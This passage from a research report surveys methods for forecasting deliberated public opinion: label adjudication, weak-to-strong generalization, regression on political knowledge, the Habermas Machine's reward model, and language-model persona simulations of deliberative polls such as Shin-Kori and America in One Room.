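Krause and colleagues trained their network on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades from screening centres and from ophthalmologists working alone. They used only 3,737 adjudicated photographs, 0.22% as many, for *tuning*, which meant comparing versions of the network and choosing settings such as image resolution. For moderate or worse disease, the new network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random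 diseased photograph above a random healthy one. The new network graded about as well as an individual specialist.

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with a substantial improvement, but the new network also had more training data, sharper images and a newer architecture. Sharper images alone took the AUC to 0.960. Nobody trained the same network with and without tuning on the adjudicated set, so the effect of the discussions is unknown.

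There is better evidence that adjudicated labels helped the team measure progress. In detecting even mild disease, sharper images seemed to improve the network by only about 1% when it was measured against majority votes. Measured against the adjudicated grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984, with narrower margins of error. A developer of predictors could use a few hundred slow judgments this way even if they were far too few to train on. Krause and colleagues published their adjudicated grades for Messidor-2, a public set of retinal photographs, and left the effect of training on adjudicated labels to future work.

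### Students that outdo their supervisors

A model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model played the supervisor. Its answers, mistakes included, became the training labels for a much larger "student". The researchers compared that student with a copy trained on correct labels, and calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

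PGR = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the PGR is 50%. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero for the weakest supervisors. On comparisons from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the PGR was usually about 10%.

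That last task is the closest to forecasting human judgment, and it had the worst result. The successes probably occurred because a large model can already do the task, so even poor labels are enough to show which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers when they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. But when EleutherAI, the research group behind Mallen and Belrose's paper, tried several modifications, only this one showed possible signs of a consistent gain, and it did not help in Mallen and Belrose's own experiment.

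For predictors of deliberation, the worry is instead that a student will fit its labels too well and learn to reproduce the supervisor's judgments. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student would copy the supervisor perfectly and be no more accurate than it. Likewise, a model trained on an endless supply of clicks would become an excellent predictor of fast judgments. In their experiments, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once.

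Using correct labels to choose when to stop training raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because their set-up assumes that nobody has correct labels. A developer who has collected some deliberated labels can use those to choose when to stop.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging, but this may be because a small model's mistakes are peculiar to small models and hard for a large one to reproduce. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems will probably model human behavior much more accurately. Language models train on text that contains many hasty human opinions, so human errors may be easier for them to imitate than those of Qwen-1.5 0.5B. If so, Mallen and Belrose's results overstate the value of quick labels from people.

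Later work has tried to get more out of weak labels by discarding those likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to estimate, from a weak model's internal activity, whether its answer was right. They then trained student models only on the answers the network rated most likely to be right. In one test of general knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% on filtered labels and 81.2% on correct labels. Across eight such pairings of weak model and student, filtered labels did as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

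A developer can't read a hurried rater's internal activity, though response times or browsing records might partly replace it. A filter also removes the cases that fool the supervisor, so the student has only its own knowledge to rely on in those cases. That knowledge may be enough for a school science question, but it gives little guidance on what a particular person would conclude.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents' best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that using one of the agents' ideas at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a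 gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited attempts and received a score for each one based on those labels. These labels therefore guided the choice of method, much as the adjudicated photographs did for Krause and colleagues. A developer who wanted to repeat this with slow judgments would first have to pay for enough of them to give reliable scores.

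### Choosing the cases to deliberate on

The methods so far choose cases for expensive labels at random or by disagreement among raters. *Uncertainty sampling* chooses the cases about which the model is least certain. Mallen and Belrose trained their model on weak labels, then spent the rest of the budget on correct labels for the questions to which it gave a probability closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% (±2 points) to 79% (±1 point). It made no difference at the other budgets they tested. The labellers also have to wait until the first stage of training has finished, which is awkward for a panel of busy experts.

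When quick raters share mistakes, a model trained on their labels will be confident about the cases they all got wrong. Uncertainty sampling will therefore skip those cases, just as the retina specialists passed over the photographs on which they agreed. It may also use many deliberated labels on questions that stay near 50% because people remain divided however long they talk. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) shows mathematically that a label's value depends on whether its information is relevant to the classifications still in doubt, and that a label carrying more information overall can be less useful.

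A developer can get around the first weakness by choosing cases partly at random. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives each case some probability of receiving each kind of label and keeps the expected cost within the budget. A developer with 10,000 cases and money for 400 deliberations might give each of the 1,000 most doubtful cases a 25% chance of deliberation and each of the other 9,000 a chance of one in 60. That yields about 250 deliberations on doubtful cases and 150 on confident ones. If the quick raters had all been fooled on 5% of the confident cases, about seven or eight of the 150 deliberations would reveal it. Those would be too few to teach a model the pattern, but the developer could look for similar cases and have people deliberate on them next.

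## Predicting each participant and adding up the results

The results of a deliberative poll are percentages calculated from participants' individual answers. A developer can therefore try to forecast the results by predicting each participant's final answer and adding up the predictions. Political scientists did something similar with ordinary regression in the 1990s, and their method does not require any answers collected after deliberation.

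### Informed opinion by regression

The analyst starts with a survey that records people's opinions, their demographic characteristics and how much they know about politics. In its simplest form, the equation is:

support = a + b × K + c × D + d × (K × D)

K is a person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is a characteristic such as owning a home (1 for owners, 0 for renters). The last term lets knowledge move the two groups in different directions. After fitting a, b, c and d to the survey, the analyst sets K to 1 for every respondent, leaves D unchanged and averages the predictions. Published studies include many characteristics and use a curve instead of a straight line to keep probabilities between 0 and 1.

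Suppose the fit for a proposed housing law gives a = 0.3, b = 0.3, c = 0.2 and d = −0.4.

| | Share of public | Average knowledge | Support now | Support if fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 60% | 0.4 | 42% | 60% |
| Owners | 40% | 0.6 | 44% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.48 | 43% | 52% |

Knowledge makes renters much more supportive of the law and owners slightly less supportive, so overall support would rise from 43% to a narrow majority.

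*Uninformed Votes* (Bartels, 1996) applied this approach to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed. An individual's chance of voting for a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, from that of a fully informed voter with the same characteristics. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out in the total. Incumbent presidents did about 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) studied policy questions and measured knowledge with factual quiz items. In its simulations, an informed public was more liberal on social issues and more conservative about how much the government should do.

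The method assumes that only knowledge changes, and that renters would come to share the opinions of better-informed renters if they learned as much. But people who follow politics closely may also differ from their neighbours in temperament, in whom they trust or in what they have at stake, and the survey may not record these differences. The equation also has no term for the other effects of deliberation, in which participants hear arguments about fairness, meet people whom the law would affect, and sometimes defer to a confident speaker. Finally, someone who does well on a general politics quiz may still not know the facts that matter for a housing law.

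A deliberative poll would provide a direct test, because the same people answer before and after deliberating. An analyst could fit the regression to the first survey and see how closely it forecasts the second. The regression cannot predict a view that well-informed people do not yet hold. In the South Korean poll, it could have forecast the large rise in support for aid to the North only if the best-informed South Koreans had already supported aid at roughly the final rate before the discussions began.

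### The Habermas Machine

A paragraph in someone's own words can reveal far more about their position than a list of demographic characteristics, and a language model can use it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this basis at Google DeepMind. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. People still do the deliberating, but they communicate only through the machine, which relies on predictions of what each person would accept. Deliberating on one question takes about 15 minutes.

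1. About five participants each spend up to five minutes writing an opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements of the group's common ground.
3. A much smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates. This is the *personalised reward model*.
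4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots, holds a simulated election and keeps the winner.
5. By repeating steps 2 to 4, the system produces several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and a real election selects one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the selected statement. The system generates revised statements with the critiques as extra input, the participants rank them, and at the end each person chooses between the initial winner and the revised one.

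The personalised reward model takes the question, one participant's opinion (and later the critique) and one candidate statement, and gives the statement a score. Tessler and colleagues trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using the same formula for turning scores into preferences as the Atari reward model. Unlike the Atari model, which gave each clip a single score for everybody, it can score the same statement high for one participant and low for another. It can also start from one paragraph by a new participant, with no history of their answers, whereas the collaborative filters of 2018 had to characterise most users from a handful of probabilities.

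The rule for combining the scores can determine the result. Suppose the model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each of five people would agree with each of three statements.

| Participant | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Eve | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 4 |

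The Habermas Machine uses only each person's predicted ranking of the statements. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. The full rule, the Schulze method, also settles elections in which no statement beats all the others, and it prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. A forerunner of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), combined the scores themselves. Its main rule would choose B, which has the highest average score. An alternative rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the score from the person least satisfied with each statement and would choose C.

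The choice of rule mattered less in practice than in this example. Bakker and colleagues compared several rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest level of agreement. The argument for using rankings is mainly one of principle. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that averaging scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate.

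In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but the mediators were ordinary participants who had been given some training and promised a bonus. In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. Whether a statement chosen this way deserves political authority is a separate question. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Palomo Hernández, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine.

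### How good the reward model is

The main article gives no accuracy figure for the reward model, but it mentions a comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that the team prompted without further training. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the article's supplement, describes two versions of the test. In one, the team ranked candidate statements by how probable Gemini found their wording, which is an odd way to measure agreement. In the other, they gave Gemini a person's opinion and asked it directly to rank the candidates. In both versions, Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model.

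Tessler and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the reward model's training on human preferences for this specific task. That fits the evidence that models need labels to learn what particular people will accept, even when they already have extensive knowledge of politics. But Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a current model might do much better with the same prompt.

The other evidence is indirect. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. In the forerunner, its contribution looked modest. Choosing among 16 candidates with the reward model raised agreement by 0.12 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.40 from training the statement writer. The two systems used different training data and voting rules, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

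Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements suited the particular group or would have pleased anyone. They secretly left some participants' opinions out of the process. Those participants later agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements were therefore tailored to the people whose opinions were included. The experiment cannot show how much the reward model contributed to this, because the model that wrote the statements was also given the opinions.

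The accuracy of such a model depends on whose judgments it predicts. In the forerunner, participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded the roughly one-third of training participants whose two sets of ratings disagreed too much. They also dropped pairs of statements that a person had rated within one point of each other. These are sensible ways to clean training data, but a model will score higher on consistent people with clear preferences than on everyone.

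Accuracy can also vary between participants. The 2026 paper compares a misread preference to a confusing ballot, and warns that language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. It suggests, among other things, showing participants the predicted rankings so they can correct them.

### Endorsing a statement and changing one's mind

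The reward model predicts how a person would rank a statement, given what that person has written. It does not predict what the person will end up believing. Someone can endorse a statement as a fair account of a divided group without changing their own view.

Tessler and colleagues measured changes of view separately, by asking participants before and after the session how much they agreed with a fixed position. In a virtual citizens' assembly, a demographically representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Some of their answers changed considerably.

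| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |
| Oppose free childcare from birth | 33% | 41% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows and marginal for the next three, and the childcare result was not statistically significant. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that a full citizens' assembly includes.

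These before-and-after answers are the slow judgments that a predictor of deliberation would have to forecast, and no part of the Habermas Machine forecasts them. Predicted endorsement might still help, because the more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the positions others in the group had started with. A predictor would also have to account for the procedure. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points when participants worked with the machine's statements, but did not change when a different set of participants only read and rated each other's opinions.

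A forecaster who assumed that nobody changes their mind would do fairly well on these data. Participants reported no change in their view after 60.3% of the rounds in the main experiments, and said it had moved closer to the group's after 30.1%. A useful predictor would have to identify who moves toward the group's view, and how far.

### What happens to errors when they are added up

Suppose a model predicts each person's final yes-or-no answer correctly 75% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. In a group of five, the chance that it predicts the majority correctly depends on how divided the group is.

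| Real split | Chance of predicting the right majority |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 90% |
| 4 to 1 | 79% |
| 3 to 2 | 62% |

Combining predictions of individual participants helps most when the group is unanimous, which is when a forecast is least needed. In a closely divided group, forecasts of the majority's position are less accurate than forecasts of any one member's.

Large samples have a different problem. Random mistakes average out, but they also pull the total towards 50%. If 78% of a large sample would end up in favour, the same model would count three-quarters of them correctly and wrongly add a quarter of the opponents:

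0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.64

The forecast would be 64%, even with a million participants. The developer can avoid this by adding up the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted votes, provided the model is calibrated for the people in question. Neither method corrects a mistake the model makes about everyone, such as underestimating how persuasive the briefing materials are.

Knowing every member's preferences may not be enough to predict a joint decision. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) tested this on 79 groups that each chose one of ten destinations. Its model used the members' actual ratings of all ten, so there was no error in predicting individuals. The model correctly predicted the group's choice almost 50% of the time. Ten people who tried the same task averaged 37%, and random guessing would score 10%. About half of the choices therefore depended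 on something the model could not get from the ratings. A deliberative poll avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no joint decision, but its participants still influence one another.

### Models that stand in for a person

A model can also take a participant's place in the process itself. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to do this in a consensus-finding exercise among people with diverse views, and concluded that it was feasible. They consider a representative good if the process reaches an equivalent result when it replaces the person. This standard is sensible for judging effects on the group's decision, but it can be lenient, because one member often has little effect on the result and even a poor imitation might leave it unchanged. The representatives predict how a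 person would behave during a deliberation, which is closer to the subject of this report than a survey answer is, but they do not predict the opinion the person would hold afterwards.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses DeliberationBank, a dataset whose participants never discussed anything with each other. 3,000 Americans wrote their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and five language models summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and then judged a summary. They rated how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy, and they compared it with a second summary. The researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these sets of judgments to predict a person's ratings from that person's opinion and the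 summary.

On the remaining 900, DeliberationJudge's predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human judgments. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20 overall, though such models reached as much as 0.37 on single measures. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the others took more than eight. But six people judged each summary, and the researchers split the judgments between training and testing at random. Almost every summary in the test had therefore also appeared in training with other people's ratings, which favoured DeliberationJudge. Each person judged a summary only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error any model could remove. Like the Habermas Machine's reward model, DeliberationJudge predicts a reaction to a text, and its raters gave their existing views.

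Other proposals build a lasting model of each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a set of personalised reward models that serve as potential members of a jury. Each person's reward is a mixture of a few functions that everyone shares:

r(person) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

The functions V₁ to V_K capture the main ways people's preferences differ, and the weights, which add up to 1, describe one person. As in the 2018 SVD model, once the shared part has been learned, little remains to be learned about each individual. The method learns from people's choices between pairs of outcomes, so its jurors also begin with existing preferences.

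Personal information doesn't always do much to improve predictions of what each person will say. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that information about a person helped predict how high their ratings of AI responses would be, but did not detectably help predict which of two responses they would prefer. A more flexible model without personal information raised accuracy on those comparisons by 1.11 percentage points. People may disagree less about chatbot answers than about asylum policy, in which case modeling each person would help more with political questions.

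César Hidalgo introduced the idea of *augmented democracy* in 2018. Each citizen would have a software agent that knows their preferences and helps them take part in far more political decisions than they have time for. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether an agent can predict its owner's choices, the first requirement of the idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between randomly paired proposals from a set of 67, drawn from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors fine-tuned six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3 8B, on some of these choices and tested them on others.

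The models tended to predict individual choices more accurately than a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. This is a fairly easy rule to beat, since it offers no guidance when both proposals come from the same programme. The result for the whole population is more relevant to forecasting a poll. A random sample of volunteers gave a better estimate of everyone's preferences when the researchers added the models' predictions to it than it did alone. (Another part of the thesis has agents modelled on Swiss lawmakers deliberate with one another.)

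The Brazilian volunteers had no briefing materials and no discussion, so these models also predict existing views. The same method could forecast deliberated views if some of the volunteers chose again after a deliberative poll and the models learned from those later choices. Collecting them would be expensive, but if the population result also held for them, a small deliberating sample would give a more accurate estimate than its size alone allows.

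## Simulating the discussion with language models

Most of the models described so far predict a person's existing views or their reaction to a text. A more ambitious approach is to put language models in the participants' places, have them deliberate, and poll them at the end. If this worked, organisers could rehearse a deliberative poll for a tiny fraction of the cost of bringing several hundred people together for a weekend.

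A typical simulation has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a profile for each participant, such as a 52-year-old shopkeeper from Busan who supports no party, and instructs a language model to answer as that person. The result is a *persona agent*. The same model usually plays everyone, with a different profile each time.
2. Each agent answers the survey privately.
3. The researcher adds briefing material to the agents' prompts and may poll them again.
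4. The agents discuss the question in small groups. Each in turn receives the transcript so far and adds a few sentences.
5. Each agent answers the survey once more, with the transcript in its prompt.

An agent receives an argument only as part of the text from which the model generates the agent's next answer.

The final percentages should count as a forecast only if the agents start with roughly the opinions of the people they represent, give answers that depend on what the other agents contribute, and change their opinions as real people do. The first two conditions are easier to check than the third. Real deliberative polls are expensive, so researchers can compare a simulation with only a few of them, and it may get one or two right by luck. A method that kept predicting opinion change correctly would be useful however it worked, but with so few tests, there is little reason to trust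 the next forecast of a simulation that fails the first two conditions.

### Starting opinions

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested all three conditions in South Korea. They used six language models, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, with reasoning switched off. To check the agents' starting opinions, they based the agents on 640 ready-made Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The agents answered eight questions that the researchers had taken from two national surveys and reduced to a choice between two positions.

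The agents' answers were far from the survey results and much more uniform. Asked whether family policy should promote flexible work or raise the cap on parental-leave benefits, 61% of the real respondents preferred flexible work, compared with practically all the GPT-6-sol agents. On another question, 56% of respondents preferred tax benefits for families to cash payments, compared with 11% of the agents. Over the eight questions, the models missed the real share by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. The real shares all lay between 51% and 70%, so someone who guessed 50% every time would have missed by about 9 points.

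Adding sex, age, education and region to the agents' profiles reduced GPT-6-sol's error from 41 points to 30, but adding a life story as well left it at 31. The agents also did poorly at reproducing differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where the surveys found that one group favoured a position more than another, the GPT-6-sol agents matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. Agents also varied less within groups than real people did. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices from the original questionnaire 4% to 8% of the time, while two agents did so almost half the time.

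Forcing each agent to pick a side could explain some of this. If a model gives every woman in her sixties a 60% chance of preferring one position and always outputs the more likely answer, all of those agents will choose that position. But when Jang and colleagues sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, the average gap was still 31 points, so the probabilities themselves must have been too extreme. The researchers found a similar gap when they used the surveys' original questions, and when they compared agents with American profiles against Pew Research Center polls.

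### Agents that cannot hear each other

Jang and colleagues next had the agents discuss a question for three rounds in groups of six, with three agents on each side. The transcripts looked like deliberation in that agents responded to each other's points, most gave reasons for both sides, and 41% to 50% of them, depending on the model, had changed sides by the end.

To find out whether the discussion had caused these changes, the researchers ran the same groups again as *sealed monologues*. Each agent still spoke three times and answered the same surveys, but its prompt contained only its own earlier statements. Between 39% and 44% of agents still changed sides, and the groups' final positions were nearly the same as after discussion. An average of 5.7 out of six GPT-6-sol agents ended up favouring the environment over economic growth, whether or not they saw the others' contributions. In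 five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was reliably smaller than half an agent per group.

The other agents did have some effect within individual groups, where the result of a discussion differed from that of a monologue by 0.2 to 0.6 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. These effects largely cancelled out across groups, so they had little influence on the overall percentages, which are what a poll forecast is meant to predict.

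If the other agents contribute so little, most of the movement must have another source. On six of the seven questions tested, groups of GPT-6-sol agents ended at similar positions whether they began unanimous on one side, unanimous on the other or evenly divided. They tended to finish on the side that most of the agents had chosen in the original survey. Jang and colleagues point to earlier work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which simulated partisans drifted toward the underlying model's own position whatever their persona.

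A small change to the prompt can also prevent most changes of side. When the researchers added a line to each agent's first speaking prompt stating which side the agent supported, the share that changed sides fell from between 40% and 50% to between 0% and 27%, depending on the model and on how they had assigned the sides. With GPT-6-sol it fell almost to zero. A designer can therefore make the simulated citizens more or less stubborn by including or omitting this line, but neither choice shows how stubborn the real public is.

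A convincing transcript doesn't help to distinguish the two either. Jang and colleagues had two other language models rate the discussions on standard measures of quality, such as whether speakers justified their claims and respected opposing arguments. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the others on almost every measure. The ratings are uncertain, because when two of the researchers scored a sample by hand, they often disagreed about how well a statement was justified.

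### The Shin-Kori reactors

The most direct test used a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panellists before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. Among panellists who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the second and 59.2% in the third.

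Those figures leave out undecided panellists, which makes the panel look more settled than it was. The undecided fell from 35.8% of the whole panel to 3.3%, while support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Unless many other panellists switched sides, the undecided who made up their minds split in roughly the same proportion as those who had already decided.

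For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then talked in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of the agents that chose a side favoured resuming construction.

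| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue | After discussion, told the person's real first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
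| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude Haiku 5.5 started within the margin of error of the real panel. Information raised the panel's support slightly but lowered the agents' support in five of the six models. After the discussion, all six simulations had a majority for halting construction and would have forecast the wrong decision. Their final support figures were 10 to 29 points too low. Assuming no change from the panel's first survey would have given an error of 2.2 points.

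The agents did better at comparing groups. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. On the earlier national surveys, they did no better than chance. A likely reason is that the Shin-Kori profiles included party affiliation, which the earlier ones lacked. Still, the models' estimates of support within each group were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

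For the last column, the researchers told each agent which side the real person had chosen in the first survey, unless that person had been undecided. This brought the final figures closer to the panel's, mostly because agents stayed on the side they were given. Of the agents that had answered differently after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% ended up on the assigned side. The final error was still between 5 and 16 points, which is worse than assuming no change, a prediction that uses the same information.

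A further test suggests why simulated discussion has so little effect. Each agent received an argument against its current position, and the researchers varied only the argument's label. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labelled as a fellow participant's. The percentages varied between models, but every model gave an argument less weight when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label, which is a serious defect in a simulation of small-group discussion.

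### What the models remember about Shin-Kori

The outcome of the real poll is public, and all six models gave it correctly when Jang and colleagues asked for it directly. Because a remembered result could contaminate the simulation, the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional plant called Garam, removing the date and changing some of the place names. No model's result came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away.

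Memory is unlikely to have caused the original errors, because the models had memorised a verdict in favour of resuming construction, but their agents ended up opposing it. However, the fictional name lowered initial support for resuming in five of the six models, including a drop from about 70% to 43% for GPT-6-luna. The real name may therefore have pulled the agents toward the real outcome, or the models may associate Shin-Kori with other considerations that favour completing the reactors. The summaries still mentioned the Gyeongju earthquake and the exact construction costs, so a model might have recognised the case anyway.

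Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated discussion was much thinner than the real one, which lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and moderators. Their agents had two paragraphs of information and three short turns each. The organisers of the real poll did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the comparison covers only the totals. The experiments on discussion come from one country and three policy areas. Several of the models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, and the strongest current systems might behave differently if allowed to reason at length.

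Support among decided panellists barely changed in this one poll. The experiment therefore shows that simulations can produce large shifts that did not happen, but it cannot show whether they would detect a real one.

### America in One Room

For America in One Room, another deliberative poll, organisers brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republican support for accepting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats rated the Republican Party 13 points warmer than before, and Republicans rated the Democratic Party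 14 points warmer. A control group that did not attend hardly changed.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used this poll to test five language models. They gave each agent 13 facts about a real participant, including party, age, race and income, and asked it to answer each question with a number from 0 to 10. They then asked again with balanced briefing material in the prompt. The agents never saw their earlier answers, and the main experiment included no discussion.

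The most striking results concern five statements about "those people", a phrase Wali and Tayyab take to mean supporters of the other party. The table shows how much average agreement with these statements changed.

| "Those people..." | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| just don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| believe some things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
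| are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| have good reasons, but there are better ones on the other side | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with the "good reasons" statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

On Wali and Tayyab's measure, the average in the sixth row, real participants became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's agents became more hostile. The agents of three other models became less hostile, but by much more than people did (Gemini 2.0 Flash −1.36, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −1.04 and Llama 3.3 70B −1.42). DeepSeek V3's agents hardly changed (+0.02). Wali and Tayyab call these failures reversal, overshoot and rigidity, respectively.

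The size of the overshoot is doubtful because the average mixes statements with opposite meanings. Agreeing that the other side has good reasons is friendly, so people's increased agreement with that statement cancels part of their reduced hostility on the others. The last row reverses the sign for that statement. This makes the human shift about three times as large, and Gemini then overshoots it by a factor of about two instead of six and a half. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction.

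The wording of the statements also affected the results. "Those people" is vague, especially for the 200 independents, who have no obvious opposing party. When Wali and Tayyab left out the independents and named the other party in each statement, Gemini's shift shrank to −0.34, which they describe as close to the human one, and GPT-5.1's shrank to +0.24. Much of Gemini's apparent overshoot therefore depended on the statements not naming the other party.

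When the statements named the agents' own party, the two models' results reversed. GPT-5.1's agents became less critical of it (−1.09) and Gemini's more critical (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab conclude that each model conforms to a stereotype of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing, and call this *self-sycophancy*. They accept that their evidence can't distinguish this from other associations the models learned in training. The explanation also fits Gemini's results poorly. They say Gemini's stereotype is that partisans favour their own party, but its agents became more critical of that party.

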